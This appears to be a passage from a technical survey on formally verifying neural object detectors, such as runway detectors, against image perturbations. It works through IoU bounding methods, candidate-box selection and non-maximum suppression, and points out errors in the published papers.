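| Kouvaros and colleagues | 10⁻¹³ to 0.001 | 0.00005 to 0.05 | 0.0005 to 0.05 | not tested |
| Brückner and colleagues | not tested | 0.01 to 1.0 | 0.01 to 1.0 | 0.01 to 1.0 |

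If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.002 is about half a grey level in an ordinary image file, which has 256 levels, so the set of allowed images contains no other image stored at that precision. A brightness shift of 0.02 is about five grey levels, and a shift of 0.1 is about 25.

Even for a single network, a change of the same numerical size can be mild or severe depending on its type. Kouvaros and colleagues proved their network robust on 16 of 20 images for brightness shifts of up to 0.05 and on 18 for contrast changes of the same size. For noise, they proved it robust on all 20 images at 10⁻⁸ but on none at 0.001. The property they tested is also very strict, because no predicted point may move by even one pixel.

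The contrast value α in two of the papers must be an offset from 1, as in the contrast formula above, although both print it as a multiplier. Cohen and colleagues write the contrast set as x₀ · α, with α starting at 0, and Kouvaros and colleagues also multiply the image by α, for values such as −0.05 to 0.05. Read literally, these formulas would make every image almost black. Cohen and colleagues can't have tested such images, because they certified most of their digit images at a contrast value of 0.001, and a network can't find randomly placed digits in an almost black image. They must also have used ranges for brightness. Their brightness set, as printed, contains just one image for each value of α, so plain interval arithmetic would give the exact output, yet it never proved a single box stable in their experiments.

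Brückner and colleagues give neither a formula nor a pixel scale for ε, but their results narrow down the possibilities. Under contrast changes, their 64 × 64 YOLOv3 model is robust on 49 of 50 images at ε = 0.8 and on none at ε = 1.0. The contrast formula above would explain this drop. At 0.8 the faintest allowed image keeps a fifth of its contrast, while at 1.0 the factor reaches zero and the image is completely black, or uniformly grey if contrast is scaled around the average. Nobody could locate a runway in such an image, so a failure at 1.0 is not evidence of a fault in the detector.

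For brightness, the tests probably allow pixel values outside the normal range, since a linear layer cannot cut them off. If values ran from 0 to 1 and the software cut off anything outside that range, a shift of 1.0 would allow both an entirely black image and an entirely white one, yet the same YOLOv3 model is robust on 28 of 50 images at that size. A wider pixel scale, such as 0 to 255, could also explain this result. That seems unlikely for the YOLOv2 model at least, because it fails on all 50 images at 0.8, which would be less than one grey level. With a 0 to 1 scale and no cutoff, the brightest image at a shift of 1.0 would have values between 1 and 2. The differences between pixels would remain, so a detector could still find the runway, but no camera produces such an image. Some counterexamples at large ε may therefore be images that the detector could never receive.

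For blur, ε is probably the upper limit of z, as in the earlier work by Brückner and Lomuscio. If so, ε = 1.0 includes the fully blurred image, in which each pixel is the average of five pixels along a line. This image is realistic, unlike the extremes for brightness and contrast.

### When the true box moves

IoUCert assumes, as Cohen and colleagues do, that the true box stays fixed. This assumption is sound for changes in noise, brightness and contrast, which leave the object in place.

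Motion blur is a borderline case because it can widen the visible object. A kernel of size 5 smears each edge by up to two pixels, so a runway 10 pixels wide could leave a trace 14 pixels wide. If an annotator drew the box around the whole trace, its IoU with the original box would be 10/14, or about 0.71. The original box remains a reasonable choice because the kernels are symmetric and don't move the object's centre. For small objects, though, keeping the original box uses up some of the permitted error.

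The assumption fails for translation, scaling and rotation. If the image shifts sideways by 25 pixels and the runway is 60 pixels wide, a detector that follows the runway perfectly has an IoU of 35/85, about 0.41, with the old box. It therefore fails at a threshold of 0.5, while a detector that leaves its box in the old position passes. Scaling causes the same problem. If the image grows by a factor of 1.5 around the centre of the runway, the new true box has 2.25 times the area of the old one, so their IoU is 1/2.25, or about 0.44.

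The property therefore needs a true box that depends on the transformation. Write T for the transformation, κ for its parameters (such as an angle or a shift), K for their permitted range, and g(κ) for the true box after the transformation. The single-object property from IoUCert then becomes:

for every κ in K, D(T(x₀, κ)) contains exactly one box b, class(b) = class(g), score(b) ≥ τ_class, and IoU(b, g(κ)) ≥ τ_iou.

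K must also be small enough to keep the whole object in the image, or the definition must specify the correct output when the object is partly or wholly outside it.

For translation and scaling, g(κ) can be computed from the old box alone. For rotation, the annotation has to include the object's outline, or a runway's four corners, because detectors draw upright rectangles and the old box doesn't determine the new one. For example, a ball 30 pixels across has the same upright box at every angle, but if the verifier rotated the old box by 10° and drew an upright rectangle around it, that rectangle would be almost 35 pixels wide.

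A moving true box also brings back the dependency problem. Suppose the image shifts by anything from −10 to 10 pixels and the detector follows the 60-pixel runway perfectly, so the real IoU is always 1. A verifier that computes separate intervals for the edges of the two boxes must allow for a prediction at one end of the range and a true box at the other, which lowers its bound on the IoU to 40/80 = 0.5. Splitting the range into one-pixel pieces raises the bound to 59/61, about 0.97.

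For translation, the verifier can subtract the shift from the predicted edges and compare the result with the original box, because moving both boxes by the same amount leaves their IoU unchanged. Subtraction is linear, so linear bounds can account for the shift. This does not work for rotation, because rotating an upright predicted box back would give a tilted rectangle.

### Geometric verification in 2025 and 2026

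Three recent papers on verifying networks against geometric changes all deal with classifiers. A stop sign is still a stop sign after a small rotation, so the property to verify for a classifier can stay the same. The set of rotated images is harder to describe, because pixel values do not change linearly with the angle, even though a rotation has only one parameter. To find the new value of a pixel, the software traces its position back into the original image, where it usually falls between pixels, and takes a weighted average of the nearest four. As the angle changes, this position moves across light and dark areas, so the value rises and falls. A noise set cannot be used instead, because moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixel values by 1, the full range, and noise of that size allows every possible image.

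*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a method that bounds each pixel's value from below and above with straight lines, as functions of the angle. For the lower line, it calculates the value at several angles and fits a line just beneath these samples. The line might still be too high between samples, so the method also bounds how fast the gap between value and line can change. Suppose the gap is 0.02 in the middle of an interval 0.1° wide and changes by at most 0.5 per degree. The gap is then at least 0.02 − 0.5 · 0.05 = −0.005 throughout the interval, so lowering the line by 0.005 makes it valid there. Super-DeepG runs up to 526 times faster than its predecessor, DeepG, and works inside the verifier used in the VerifIoU experiments. Runway detection motivates the paper, but the property in it compares class scores and involves no boxes.

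*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) models the movement of the camera, which can turn about three axes and shift along three. For a flat surface such as a runway, a formula called a homography maps one view to another, including the effects of perspective. The case study is a network that classifies whether a runway is visible. The approach suits runway detectors particularly well because the same homography that moves the pixels would also move the runway's corners and so give the new true box, although the paper does not take this step.

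Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, handle much larger networks, including vision transformers and video classifiers. Their method turns a search over several parameters into a search along a single curve, and looks for the point where the network comes closest to failing. In theory the search can find the wrong minimum and validate a network that is not robust. They identify conditions that rule this out, and their experiments produced no incorrect validations on a large set of benchmarks. Extending such a search to detectors would require both a new definition of the true box and a way to handle jumps in the IoU. The search depends on a limit to how abruptly the output can change, but the IoU of the highest-scoring box can jump when a different box gets the highest score.

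## Bounding the overlap with the true box

To prove a property with an overlap threshold τ, a verifier must show that the IoU is at least τ for every box the detector might return. Bound propagation gives ranges for the network's outputs, which the verifier turns into a range for the IoU. The overlap condition holds on every image in the perturbation set if the lower end of this range is at least τ, and fails on every image if the upper end is below τ.

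Suppose the true box is [0, 0, 10, 10] (left, top, right, bottom), and bound propagation shows that each edge of the predicted box is within 1 of the true edge. Write w and h for the predicted box's width and height, p and q for the width and height of the shared region, and G for the true box's area, here 100. Then

IoU = pq / (wh + G − pq).

### Removing the division

Most verifiers do not support division, according to Elboher and colleagues. They avoid it by multiplying both sides of IoU > τ by the union, which is always positive:

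shared area − τ · union > 0.

Extra layers after the network's output compute the two areas, and a final neuron computes their difference. The verifier then only has to prove that one output is positive, as it would for a classifier.

The edges of the shared region can be computed with only ReLUs, because the true box is fixed. For example, if z₀ is the predicted left edge and g₀ the true one, the left edge of the shared region is max(z₀, g₀) = g₀ + ReLU(z₀ − g₀). The areas are harder to bound, because the shared area and the predicted box's area are each the product of a width and a height that vary. Elboher and colleagues describe their condition as linear, and it is linear in the two areas, but the verifier still has to bound those products.

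The test also determines only whether the IoU exceeds a single τ. To find the margin, a user has to repeat the test with other thresholds.

### Interval arithmetic, one operation at a time

The simplest way to bound the IoU is to apply interval arithmetic to each operation in its formula. Cohen and colleagues use this as their baseline.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted width w, and height h | 9 − 1 = 8 | 11 − (−1) = 12 |
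| Predicted area wh | 8 · 8 = 64 | 12 · 12 = 144 |
| Shared width p, and height q | 9 − 1 = 8 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Shared area pq | 8 · 8 = 64 | 10 · 10 = 100 |
| Union | 64 + 100 − 100 = 64 | 144 + 100 − 64 = 180 |
| IoU | 64/180 = 0.36 | 100/64 = 1.56 |

The upper bound is useless here because an IoU cannot exceed 1. The lower bound of 0.36 is valid but too low to prove that the IoU meets a threshold of 0.5. The dependency problem arises again because the lower bound combines the shared area of an 8 × 8 box with the total area of a 12 × 12 box, and no single box has both.

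Removing the division does not help by itself. With τ = 0.5, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 64 − 0.5 · 180 = −26 for Elboher and colleagues' test. This is below zero, so the result is also inconclusive. The two calculations always agree, because 64/180 is above τ exactly when 64 − τ · 180 is above zero.

The benefit comes when the verifier uses linear bounds on the added layers. In the example, p = 10 − ReLU(z₀) − ReLU(10 − z₂), where z₂ is the predicted right edge. The usual upper lines for the two ReLUs are (z₀ + 1)/2 and (11 − z₂)/2. Substituting them, and using w = z₂ − z₀, gives

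p ≥ 4 + w/2, and likewise q ≥ 4 + h/2.

For the products, p and q are both at least 8, so (p − 8)(q − 8) ≥ 0, which rearranges to pq ≥ 8p + 8q − 64. Inserting the bounds on p and q turns this into pq ≥ 4w + 4h. In the same way, (12 − w)(h − 8) ≥ 0 gives wh ≤ 8w + 12h − 96. The quantity in the test is pq − 0.5 · (wh + 100 − pq), or 1.5pq − 0.5wh − 50, and so it is at least

1.5(4w + 4h) − 0.5(8w + 12h − 96) − 50 = 2w − 2.

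Since w is at least 8, the result is at least 14, which proves that the overlap meets the 0.5 threshold. The linear bounds work because they bound both areas in terms of w and h, so they no longer pair a small shared area with a large predicted one. A verifier can also carry these expressions back through the detector to the image, which lets it account for edges that move together.

Brückner and colleagues nevertheless criticise the approach for its loose bounds on maxima, minima and division. The encoding above contains no division, but its bounds on maxima and minima get looser as the ranges widen.

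### Exact bounds when the edges vary independently

VerifIoU bounds the IoU outside the network. It first computes an interval for each of the four edges of the predicted box, then finds the exact lowest and highest IoU among all boxes whose edges lie in those intervals. It can do this because the IoU depends on each edge in a simple way. Brückner and colleagues corrected typos in the derivatives that Cohen and colleagues published, so the argument is worth working through from the start.

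Take the predicted left edge and hold the other three fixed. While it is to the left of the true left edge, moving it right removes area only from outside the true box. The shared area stays the same, the union shrinks, and the IoU rises. Once the edge has passed the true one, moving it further right reduces the shared area at rate q and the union at rate h − q. Writing U for the union, the IoU therefore changes at the rate

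(−q · U + pq · (h − q)) / U² = −q · (G + (w − p)h) / U².

Substituting U = wh + G − pq gives the second form. Every term in its bracket is positive or zero and G is positive, so the IoU falls as long as the boxes overlap. The same argument works for the other three edges, so as any one edge moves, the IoU rises until that edge reaches its true position and falls afterwards, wherever the other edges are.

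The one exception is that the IoU stays at 0 when the boxes do not overlap. Rezatofighi, Tsoi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalized Intersection over Union* that this plateau is a problem when training a detector, but it is not a problem here because the IoU cannot fall below 0.

The verifier finds the maximum directly by putting each edge at its true position if the interval contains that position, and otherwise at the end of the interval nearest to it. In the example, all four edges can be at their true positions, so the maximum is 1.

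The minimum has every edge at one end of its interval, because a quantity that rises and then falls is lowest at an end. Four edges with two ends each give 16 boxes to check. In the example, a pair of opposite edges can both be 1 unit inside the true box (width 8, shared width 8), both be 1 unit outside it (width 12, shared width 10), or both shift by 1 unit in the same direction (width 10, shared width 9).

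| Left and right edges, top and bottom edges (in either order) | Boxes | Shared area | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside, inside | 1 | 64 | 100 | 0.640 |
| inside, shifted | 4 | 72 | 108 | 0.667 |
| shifted, shifted | 4 | 81 | 119 | 0.681 |
| inside, outside | 2 | 80 | 116 | 0.690 |
| shifted, outside | 4 | 90 | 130 | 0.692 |
| outside, outside | 1 | 100 | 144 | 0.694 |

The exact minimum is 0.64, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5. Interval arithmetic on the same four intervals could guarantee only 0.36.

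Checking only the end of each interval that is further from the true edge can give the wrong answer, because the nearer end can give a lower IoU. If the other three edges are correct, moving the left edge inwards by d gives an IoU of (10 − d)/10, and moving it outwards by d gives 10/(10 + d). In both cases the IoU is the shorter width divided by the longer. An error of 1 inwards therefore gives 0.9, while a larger error of 1.05 outwards gives about 0.905. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) uses this one-dimensional formula to work out how far the IoU can fall when two versions of a model place an edge up to ε apart.

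Suppose the true box is square and each predicted edge can be off by up to a fraction a of its side. The exact minimum overlap is (1 − 2a)², while interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of (1 − 2a)² / (1 + 8a). The exact minimum meets a threshold of 0.5 for errors of up to 14.6% of the side, while the interval bound meets it only for errors of up to 6.5%. For a box 60 pixels wide, these limits are nearly 9 pixels and nearly 4 pixels.

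The intervals can also be so wide that they allow a box whose left edge is to the right of its right edge. Rossetti (2026), in the blog post *VerifIoU*, notes that the lower bound then drops to 0. Detectors in the SSD and YOLO families cannot produce such a box, because their formulas always give a positive width and height.

### Bounds on the centre and size

SSD and YOLO networks output offsets that determine a box's centre and size. The box's left and right edges are z₀ = c − w/2 and z₂ = c + w/2, where c is the horizontal position of the centre and w is the width. Both edges depend on c and w, so treating the edges as independent loses information.

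Suppose the offsets put the centre between 4 and 6 and the width between 9 and 11. The left edge then lies between 4 − 5.5 = −1.5 and 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, and the right edge between 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 and 6 + 5.5 = 11.5. Treated as independent, these intervals allow widths from 8.5 − 1.5 = 7 to 11.5 + 1.5 = 13 and centres from 3.5 to 6.5, both wider than the original ranges.

Brückner and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping the original ranges as constraints on the edges. In the example, the horizontal constraints are

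8 ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ 12 and 9 ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ 11.

The sum is twice the centre and the difference is the width. A box with edges at 1.5 and 8.5 satisfies the edge intervals but fails the constraint on the difference. With z₀ and z₂ as axes, the edge intervals form a square with an area of 9, and the constraints on the sum and difference form a tilted rectangle inside it with an area of 4. If the vertical position and height have the same ranges, the constraints leave 16/81 of the boxes that the edge intervals allow, or about a fifth.

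The formulas that turn offsets into centres and sizes are nonlinear, but they do not loosen the constraints, because each centre coordinate, width or height depends on a single offset and always increases with it. A range of offsets therefore corresponds to exactly one range of positions or sizes. For instance, a 50-pixel anchor with a width offset between 0.1 and 0.3 gives a width between 50 · e^0.1 and 50 · e^0.3, about 55.3 and 67.5 pixels. Brückner and colleagues use the inverse mapping: they search over the edges of the box, convert them back into offsets, and require those offsets to lie within the bounds from the network. This avoids approximating the exponential or sigmoid with lines.

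Checking the 16 combinations of extreme centres and sizes is enough to find the lower bound. As a box of fixed size slides past the true box, the IoU rises, may stay level, and then falls. As a box widens around a fixed centre, the IoU rises up to some width and then falls. The minimum is therefore at an end of each range, as it was for independent edges. In the example, with the same ranges horizontally and vertically, the worst box is 9 × 9 and off-centre by 1 in each direction. Its intersection with the true box is 8.5 · 8.5 = 72.25, the union is 81 + 100 − 72.25 = 108.75, and the IoU is 0.66.

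If the verifier converts to edge intervals first, the worst box is 7 × 7 and its IoU is 0.49, just below the usual threshold. Plain interval arithmetic on those edges gives a lower bound of only 49/220, or 0.22. All three lower bounds are valid for the same network output.

The maximum needs more points, because the best width depends on the centre. Suppose the centre is at 4, the width can be anything from 9 to 13, and the top and bottom edges are correct. The IoU is 0.81 at a width of 9 and 0.77 at a width of 13, but it reaches 0.83 at a width of 12, where the predicted right edge meets the true one. Brückner and colleagues therefore list 13 points for the left and right edges:

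- the 4 corners of the tilted region;
- the 8 points where one of its four border lines crosses the true position of the left or right edge;
- the true left and right edges themselves.

The top and bottom edges have another 13, so there are 13 · 13 = 169 combinations. The verifier discards those that violate the constraints, computes the IoU of the rest, and keeps the lowest and highest values. The number of combinations is the same for every network and every box.

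The published pseudocode for this step incorrectly starts the lower bound at 0 and the upper bound at 1. Every IoU lies between those values, so checking the points could never improve either bound. An implementation has to start the lower bound at 1 and the upper bound at 0.

Brückner and colleagues call their bounds optimal, which is correct for a given set of offset ranges. But the network may never produce the worst centre and the worst size on the same image. The verifier replaces the linear expressions for the offsets with plain numbers before computing the IoU, so it cannot rule out such combinations without splitting the problem and computing narrower ranges.

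### How much the tighter bounds help

Cohen and colleagues measured "certified box accuracy", the share of images on which the lower bound on the IoU reaches 0.5. They used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and runway images from the LARD dataset. The results below all use CROWN to bound the edges, so only the method for bounding the IoU differs.

| Images and change | Size of change | Interval arithmetic | Exact bound |
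|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise | 0.0002 | 97.4% | 100% |
| MNIST, noise | 0.0004 | 0% | 66.6% |
| MNIST, brightness | 0.001 | 17.9% | 92.3% |
| LARD, noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| LARD, noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| LARD, brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| LARD, brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| LARD, contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| LARD, contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The samples appear to be small. The percentages for noise and brightness are consistent with 39 digit images and 36 runway images, so a single image would change a percentage by almost three points. Most of the differences are much larger than that. Computing the exact bound takes negligible time compared with bounding the network's outputs.

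The bounds on the edges matter at least as much, because an exact calculation of the IoU cannot make up for wide edge intervals. When Cohen and colleagues replaced CROWN with CROWN-IBP, a looser method that relies partly on intervals, the share of runway images certified with the exact IoU bound at noise of 0.0004 fell from 97.2% to 8.3%.

Elboher and colleagues compared their added layers with both of these IoU bounds, using CROWN-IBP for the edges and a five-minute limit per query.

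| Method | MNIST: proved | MNIST: counterexample | LARD: proved | LARD: counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 207 | 0 | 235 | 0 |
| Exact bound | 240 | 0 | 263 | 0 |
| Added layers | 183 | 240 | 135 | 259 |

They report that their method solves about 70% more queries than the next best. The figure is roughly right, but the whole advantage comes from counterexamples, which α,β-CROWN searches for and the other two methods do not. On proofs alone, the exact bound does better on both datasets. One likely reason is that α,β-CROWN has to approximate the maxima, minima and products in the added layers, whereas the exact bound loses no precision there.

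The LARD figures for the added layers also contain an error. The table gives 394 solved queries but the text gives 434, and the table row adds up to 680 queries while the other rows add up to 720. Even if all 40 missing queries were proofs, there would be 175 proofs, still well below 263.

The added layers are much slower, averaging 2.7 seconds per MNIST query against 0.01 for the exact bound. The method left 257 of the 680 queries undecided, and if each of those had run for the full five minutes, they alone would have raised the average to 113 seconds. Either the verifier stopped early on them or the average excludes them, in which case the true difference may be larger.

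Brückner and colleagues compared their bounds with their own reimplementation of Cohen and colleagues' method, which works on edge intervals. They do not say whether they reimplemented the interval-arithmetic version or the exact one. Across nearly 54,000 IoU intervals on the SSD model, with brightness changes of up to 0.02, their intervals were 51% to 65% shorter on average, depending on the original interval's length. In the example above, moving from edge intervals to centre and size shortens the IoU interval by about a third, from [0.49, 1] to [0.66, 1].

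The total running time barely changed. The table shows some of the results. Apparently, the number of branches (subproblems examined) is a total over all 50 images and the time is an average per image.

| Model and change | Branches, edge intervals | Branches, centre and size | Seconds, edge intervals | Seconds, centre and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, contrast 0.02 | 84 | 72 | 31.4 | 29.7 |
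| SSD, contrast 0.05 | 562 | 550 | 163.6 | 171.5 |
| SSD, brightness 0.02 | 378 | 370 | 114.5 | 114.1 |
| SSD, brightness 0.1 | 2,103 | 2,027 | 738.8 | 731.4 |
| YOLOv2, brightness 0.1 | 639 | 627 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| YOLOv2, brightness 0.3 | 1,102 | 1,096 | 38.2 | 39.4 |

Brückner and colleagues explain this with a simple cost model. Suppose the search with the looser bounds has n branches and the tighter bounds avoid s of them. Each branch costs c_prop for bounding the network's outputs, plus c_base for the looser IoU bounds or c_opt for the tighter ones. The time saved is then

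s · (c_opt + c_prop) − n · (c_opt − c_base).

Tighter bounds save time overall if the percentage of branches they avoid exceeds the percentage of each branch's time spent on the extra work. For SSD with brightness changes of up to 0.1, the search had 3.6% fewer branches, but each took 2.7% longer, so the total time fell by 1%. Differences this small may be partly noise. For SSD at contrast changes of 0.8 and 1.0, both methods examined 53 branches, but their times were equal at 0.8 and differed by 3% at 1.0.

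Intervals half as long avoid few branches, and the cost model doesn't explain why. In one setting (SSD, brightness 0.02), the number of branches fell only from 378 to 370. Brückner and colleagues also report that, in the same setting, the tighter bounds avoided over 95% of the subproblems where the original interval was longer than 0.5, but this can't be true of the search as a whole. The recorded intervals cover all of the detector's boxes, most of which can't have the highest score, and tightening the bounds on those boxes makes no difference. If too many boxes might have the highest score, the verifier can also split immediately without calculating IoU.

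In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the detector predicted only one box and the verifier did not split the problem, so a loose bound on the IoU led directly to a failed proof.

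## Which predicted box is judged: score bounds, class agreement and duplicate removal

A bound on the IoU applies to one predicted box, but the 128 × 128 YOLOv3 model produces 240 boxes for every image. The scores decide which box the detector returns, so a perturbation can change the output without moving any box. A verifier that has only a range for each score may be unable to determine which box would be returned, so it has to check every box that could have the highest score.

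### Candidate boxes

Write lᵢ and uᵢ for the lower and upper bounds on the score of box i, and L for the largest of all the lower bounds. On every image in the perturbation set, at least one box scores L or more. A box whose upper bound is below L can therefore never have the highest score, and the verifier can ignore it. Brückner and colleagues keep the others as candidates:

box i is a candidate if uᵢ ≥ L, where L = max over j of lⱼ.

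In their example, one box has a score in [0.5, 0.9] and another has a score in [0.7, 0.8]. The highest lower bound, L, is 0.7, and both upper bounds reach it, so both boxes are candidates. Because the second box always scores at least 0.7, a third box with a score in [0.2, 0.6] would drop out, whatever its position and label.

No rule based only on the score ranges could discard more boxes. If uᵢ ≥ L, the ranges allow box i to score uᵢ while every other box scores its lower bound, in which case box i has the highest score or ties for it.

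The same ranges bound the highest score:

max over j of lⱼ ≤ highest score ≤ max over j of uⱼ.

The first inequality holds because the box with the largest lower bound always scores at least that much, and the second holds because no box can score above the largest upper bound. In the example, the highest score lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The first box's score can fall to 0.5, but the second box then outscores it, so the detector still meets a score threshold of 0.6.

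In Brückner and colleagues' description, the rule keeps a box only if its upper bound exceeds L, but their pseudocode also keeps a box whose upper bound equals L. The pseudocode is correct. If two boxes had the ranges [0.7, 0.7] and [0.5, 0.7], the strict version would discard both and leave no box to check.

The verifier then bounds the IoU of each candidate separately. If the two candidates have IoU ranges of [0.62, 0.80] and [0.55, 0.71], the returned box has an IoU between 0.55 and 0.80. This proves that its IoU is at least 0.5 without determining which candidate the detector returns.

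In VerifIoU, Cohen and colleagues avoid the selection problem by assuming that the detector has already sorted its boxes by objectness. They require a range for each edge of the first box. Their test networks output only one box, so sorting changes nothing. With several candidates, each range would have to cover that edge in every candidate, which loses precision. Suppose the true box runs horizontally from 0 to 10, one candidate from −3 to 7 and the other from 3 to 13, all with the same top and bottom edges. Each candidate has an IoU of 7/13, about 0.54. The merged ranges put the left edge between −3 and 3 and the right edge between 7 and 13, so they allow a box from 3 to 7, whose IoU is only 0.4.

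### Scores that rise and fall together

The candidate rule can keep a box that never has the highest score, because it doesn't account for how the scores vary together. Suppose a brightness change α between −0.1 and 0.1 gives box A a score of 0.6 + 3α and box B a score of 0.5 + 3α. A scores higher than B on every image. But their score ranges, [0.3, 0.9] and [0.2, 0.8], overlap, so both boxes are candidates, and the proof fails if B is badly placed.

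IoUCert uses plain numerical bounds on the network's outputs, so it has to split the problem in such a case. Dividing the range of α into seven equal pieces is enough. Within each piece the scores vary by about 0.086, less than the gap of 0.1 between them, so B can be ruled out.

A verifier could instead compute a linear bound on the difference between the two scores. The terms in α cancel, leaving 0.1, so the verifier can rule out B without any splitting. Comparing every pair among 240 boxes would take 28,680 bounds, but comparing each box only with the one whose score has the largest lower bound takes 239.

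### Class agreement

A box's predicted class is the one with the highest class score. The network computes these scores from raw outputs called logits, one per class, in a way that preserves their order, so the verifier can compare the logits directly. The predicted class of a box is c on every image in the perturbation set if

the lower bound on the logit of c > the upper bound on every other logit.

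For example, suppose the logit for "runway" lies in [2.0, 3.1], the one for "taxiway" in [0.4, 1.5] and the one for "road" in [−1.0, 0.8]. The label is always "runway", because 2.0 is greater than 1.5. If the range for "taxiway" widens to [0.4, 2.2], the bounds no longer prove that the label is always "runway", although "runway" may still have the highest logit on every image.

To prove that the returned box has the right label, the verifier has to prove that every candidate box has the true class, c. It isn't enough for the candidates to agree, since they could all have the same wrong label, such as "taxiway". If the verifier can't determine one candidate's label, the proof fails, even if the network never returns that box.

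Proving that the label is always wrong does not require knowing which class the detector predicts. If the logits for "runway", "taxiway" and "road" lie in [0, 1], [2, 4] and [3, 5], the predicted class could be "taxiway" or "road", but it cannot be "runway", the correct class.

Position and class can be checked separately here because each check covers every candidate. If all candidates have enough overlap and all have the right class, so does whichever one is selected. Separate queries for several boxes cause the problem described earlier for Elboher and colleagues' method only when some box has to be correct and the verifier doesn't establish which.

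In IoUCert's experiments, the class condition probably mattered only for YOLOv2, which distinguishes 20 classes. The SSD and YOLOv3 models were trained on LARD, which has one object class according to Elboher and colleagues, so they cannot label a runway as another object. IoUCert's detailed pseudocode also omits the class check. The box-selection function returns ranges for the IoU and the score but no class, although the main procedure requires one.

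### The score that ranks the boxes

A YOLO box can be scored by its objectness, its class probability or the product of the two, and the choice affects both which box ranks first and whether a box passes a threshold. Suppose box A has an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.5, and box B has 0.7 and 0.8. A ranks first by objectness, but B ranks first by class probability and by the product (0.56 for B and 0.45 for A). A proof that assumes one ranking can therefore be about the wrong box if the deployed detector uses another.

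| Work | Score that ranks the boxes | Score that must pass a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | objectness | none |
| Brückner and colleagues, SSD | class probability | class probability |
| Brückner and colleagues, YOLO | confidence in the description, class score in the pseudocode | class score in the definition, confidence in the description |
| Liu, Chi and colleagues | confidence | confidence, inside NMS |
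| Kaulen and colleagues, competition benchmark | no ranking | confidence |

Brückner and colleagues do not say whether their YOLO score is the product of objectness and class probability. If it is, the verifier needs an extra step. When a probability is computed from one logit with the sigmoid function σ, a threshold on it converts exactly into a threshold on the logit (0.15 becomes about −1.73). A product depends on two logits, so the verifier has to multiply the ranges of the two probabilities. If objectness lies in [0.7, 0.9] and class probability in [0.6, 0.8], the range for the product is [0.42, 0.72]. The verifier cannot prove from this range that the product exceeds 0.5, even though both factors do.

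A detector could also rank boxes by one score and apply the threshold to another. The range for the highest score may then not contain the score that is compared with the threshold. Suppose the two candidates have objectness ranges of [0.5, 0.9] and [0.7, 0.8], as before, and class probability ranges of [0.1, 0.2] and [0.9, 0.95]. The largest lower bound on the class probability is 0.9, but the detector may return the first box, whose class probability is at most 0.2. The verifier would have to use the smallest lower bound among the candidates, 0.1.

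IoUCert's pseudocode takes the largest lower bound and uses the class score for both purposes. This is sound for a detector that ranks boxes by class score, but not for one that ranks them by objectness.

### Judging only the highest-scoring box

IoUCert's definition of a correct detection requires exactly one box after post-processing, but the verifier checks only the highest-scoring box. Brückner and colleagues argue in an appendix that this loses no generality.

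They assume that all post-processing schemes keep the highest-scoring box if it passes the minimum score. This is true of ordinary NMS, apart from ties, because it removes a box only when that box overlaps a higher-scoring one. It would be false for a scheme that averages overlapping boxes, since the average may not be any of the boxes the network predicted.

If the full pipeline is correct on an image with one object, it returns exactly one box, and that box is correct. By the premise, this is the highest-scoring box, so a detector that returns only the highest-scoring box is also correct.

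If the pipeline is wrong and returns only one box, the highest-scoring box is also incorrect. If it returns no boxes, the highest-scoring box did not meet the minimum score, a case the appendix leaves out of this step. If it returns several boxes, the highest-scoring one may be right or wrong.

Brückner and colleagues conclude that keeping only the highest-scoring box is at least as accurate as any other post-processing. This follows from the premise, but what the argument establishes is

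pipeline correct on x ⇒ highest-scoring box correct on x.

A certificate for the pipeline needs the converse, that the output is correct whenever the highest-scoring box is correct, but this can fail when there are several boxes. Suppose the detector places a box perfectly on the runway with a score of 0.9 and another on a taxiway with a score of 0.4. Both pass the minimum score of 0.15, and NMS keeps both because they don't overlap. The highest-scoring box is correct, but the output is not, because the definition allows only one box.

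An image on which the highest-scoring box is wrong is also a counterexample for the full pipeline. However, a proof that the highest-scoring box is correct covers only a detector that discards all other boxes.

Brückner and colleagues' SSD model outputs only its best box, so a proof about that box covers the final output. If a system instead passes every remaining box to its next stage, the proof guarantees that the best box is correct but does not rule out a false runway detection beside it.

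Attackers can produce such extra boxes deliberately. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes *Phantom Sponges*, an attack that adds many "phantom" boxes to an image to slow down NMS while preserving the original detections. Another attack, *Groundswell*, raised the number of boxes entering NMS on a YOLOv5 model from 101 to about 19,000. On an image with one object, the highest-scoring box could remain correct throughout such an attack if no phantom box outscored it.

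### What NMS requires a verifier to track

Brückner and colleagues leave NMS and images with several objects to future work because competing classes and interacting boxes make the problem combinatorially complex. Cohen and colleagues also list NMS as future work. The verification competition's YOLO benchmark also omits NMS, and it appears again in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues.

Liu, Chi and colleagues describe the result of NMS with three rules, where ι is the minimum score and η is the overlap at which one box deletes another:

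- Every box that NMS keeps scores at least ι.
- If NMS deletes a box that scores at least ι, it keeps another box of the same class that scores at least as high and has an IoU of at least η with the deleted one.
- Any two boxes of the same class that NMS keeps have an IoU below η.

To apply these rules over a whole perturbation set, a verifier must determine which boxes reach ι, each box's class, the order of their scores and how much each pair overlaps. Any of these can change between images in the set. The overlap between two predicted boxes is harder to bound than a predicted box's overlap with the true box, because eight edges can move instead of four.

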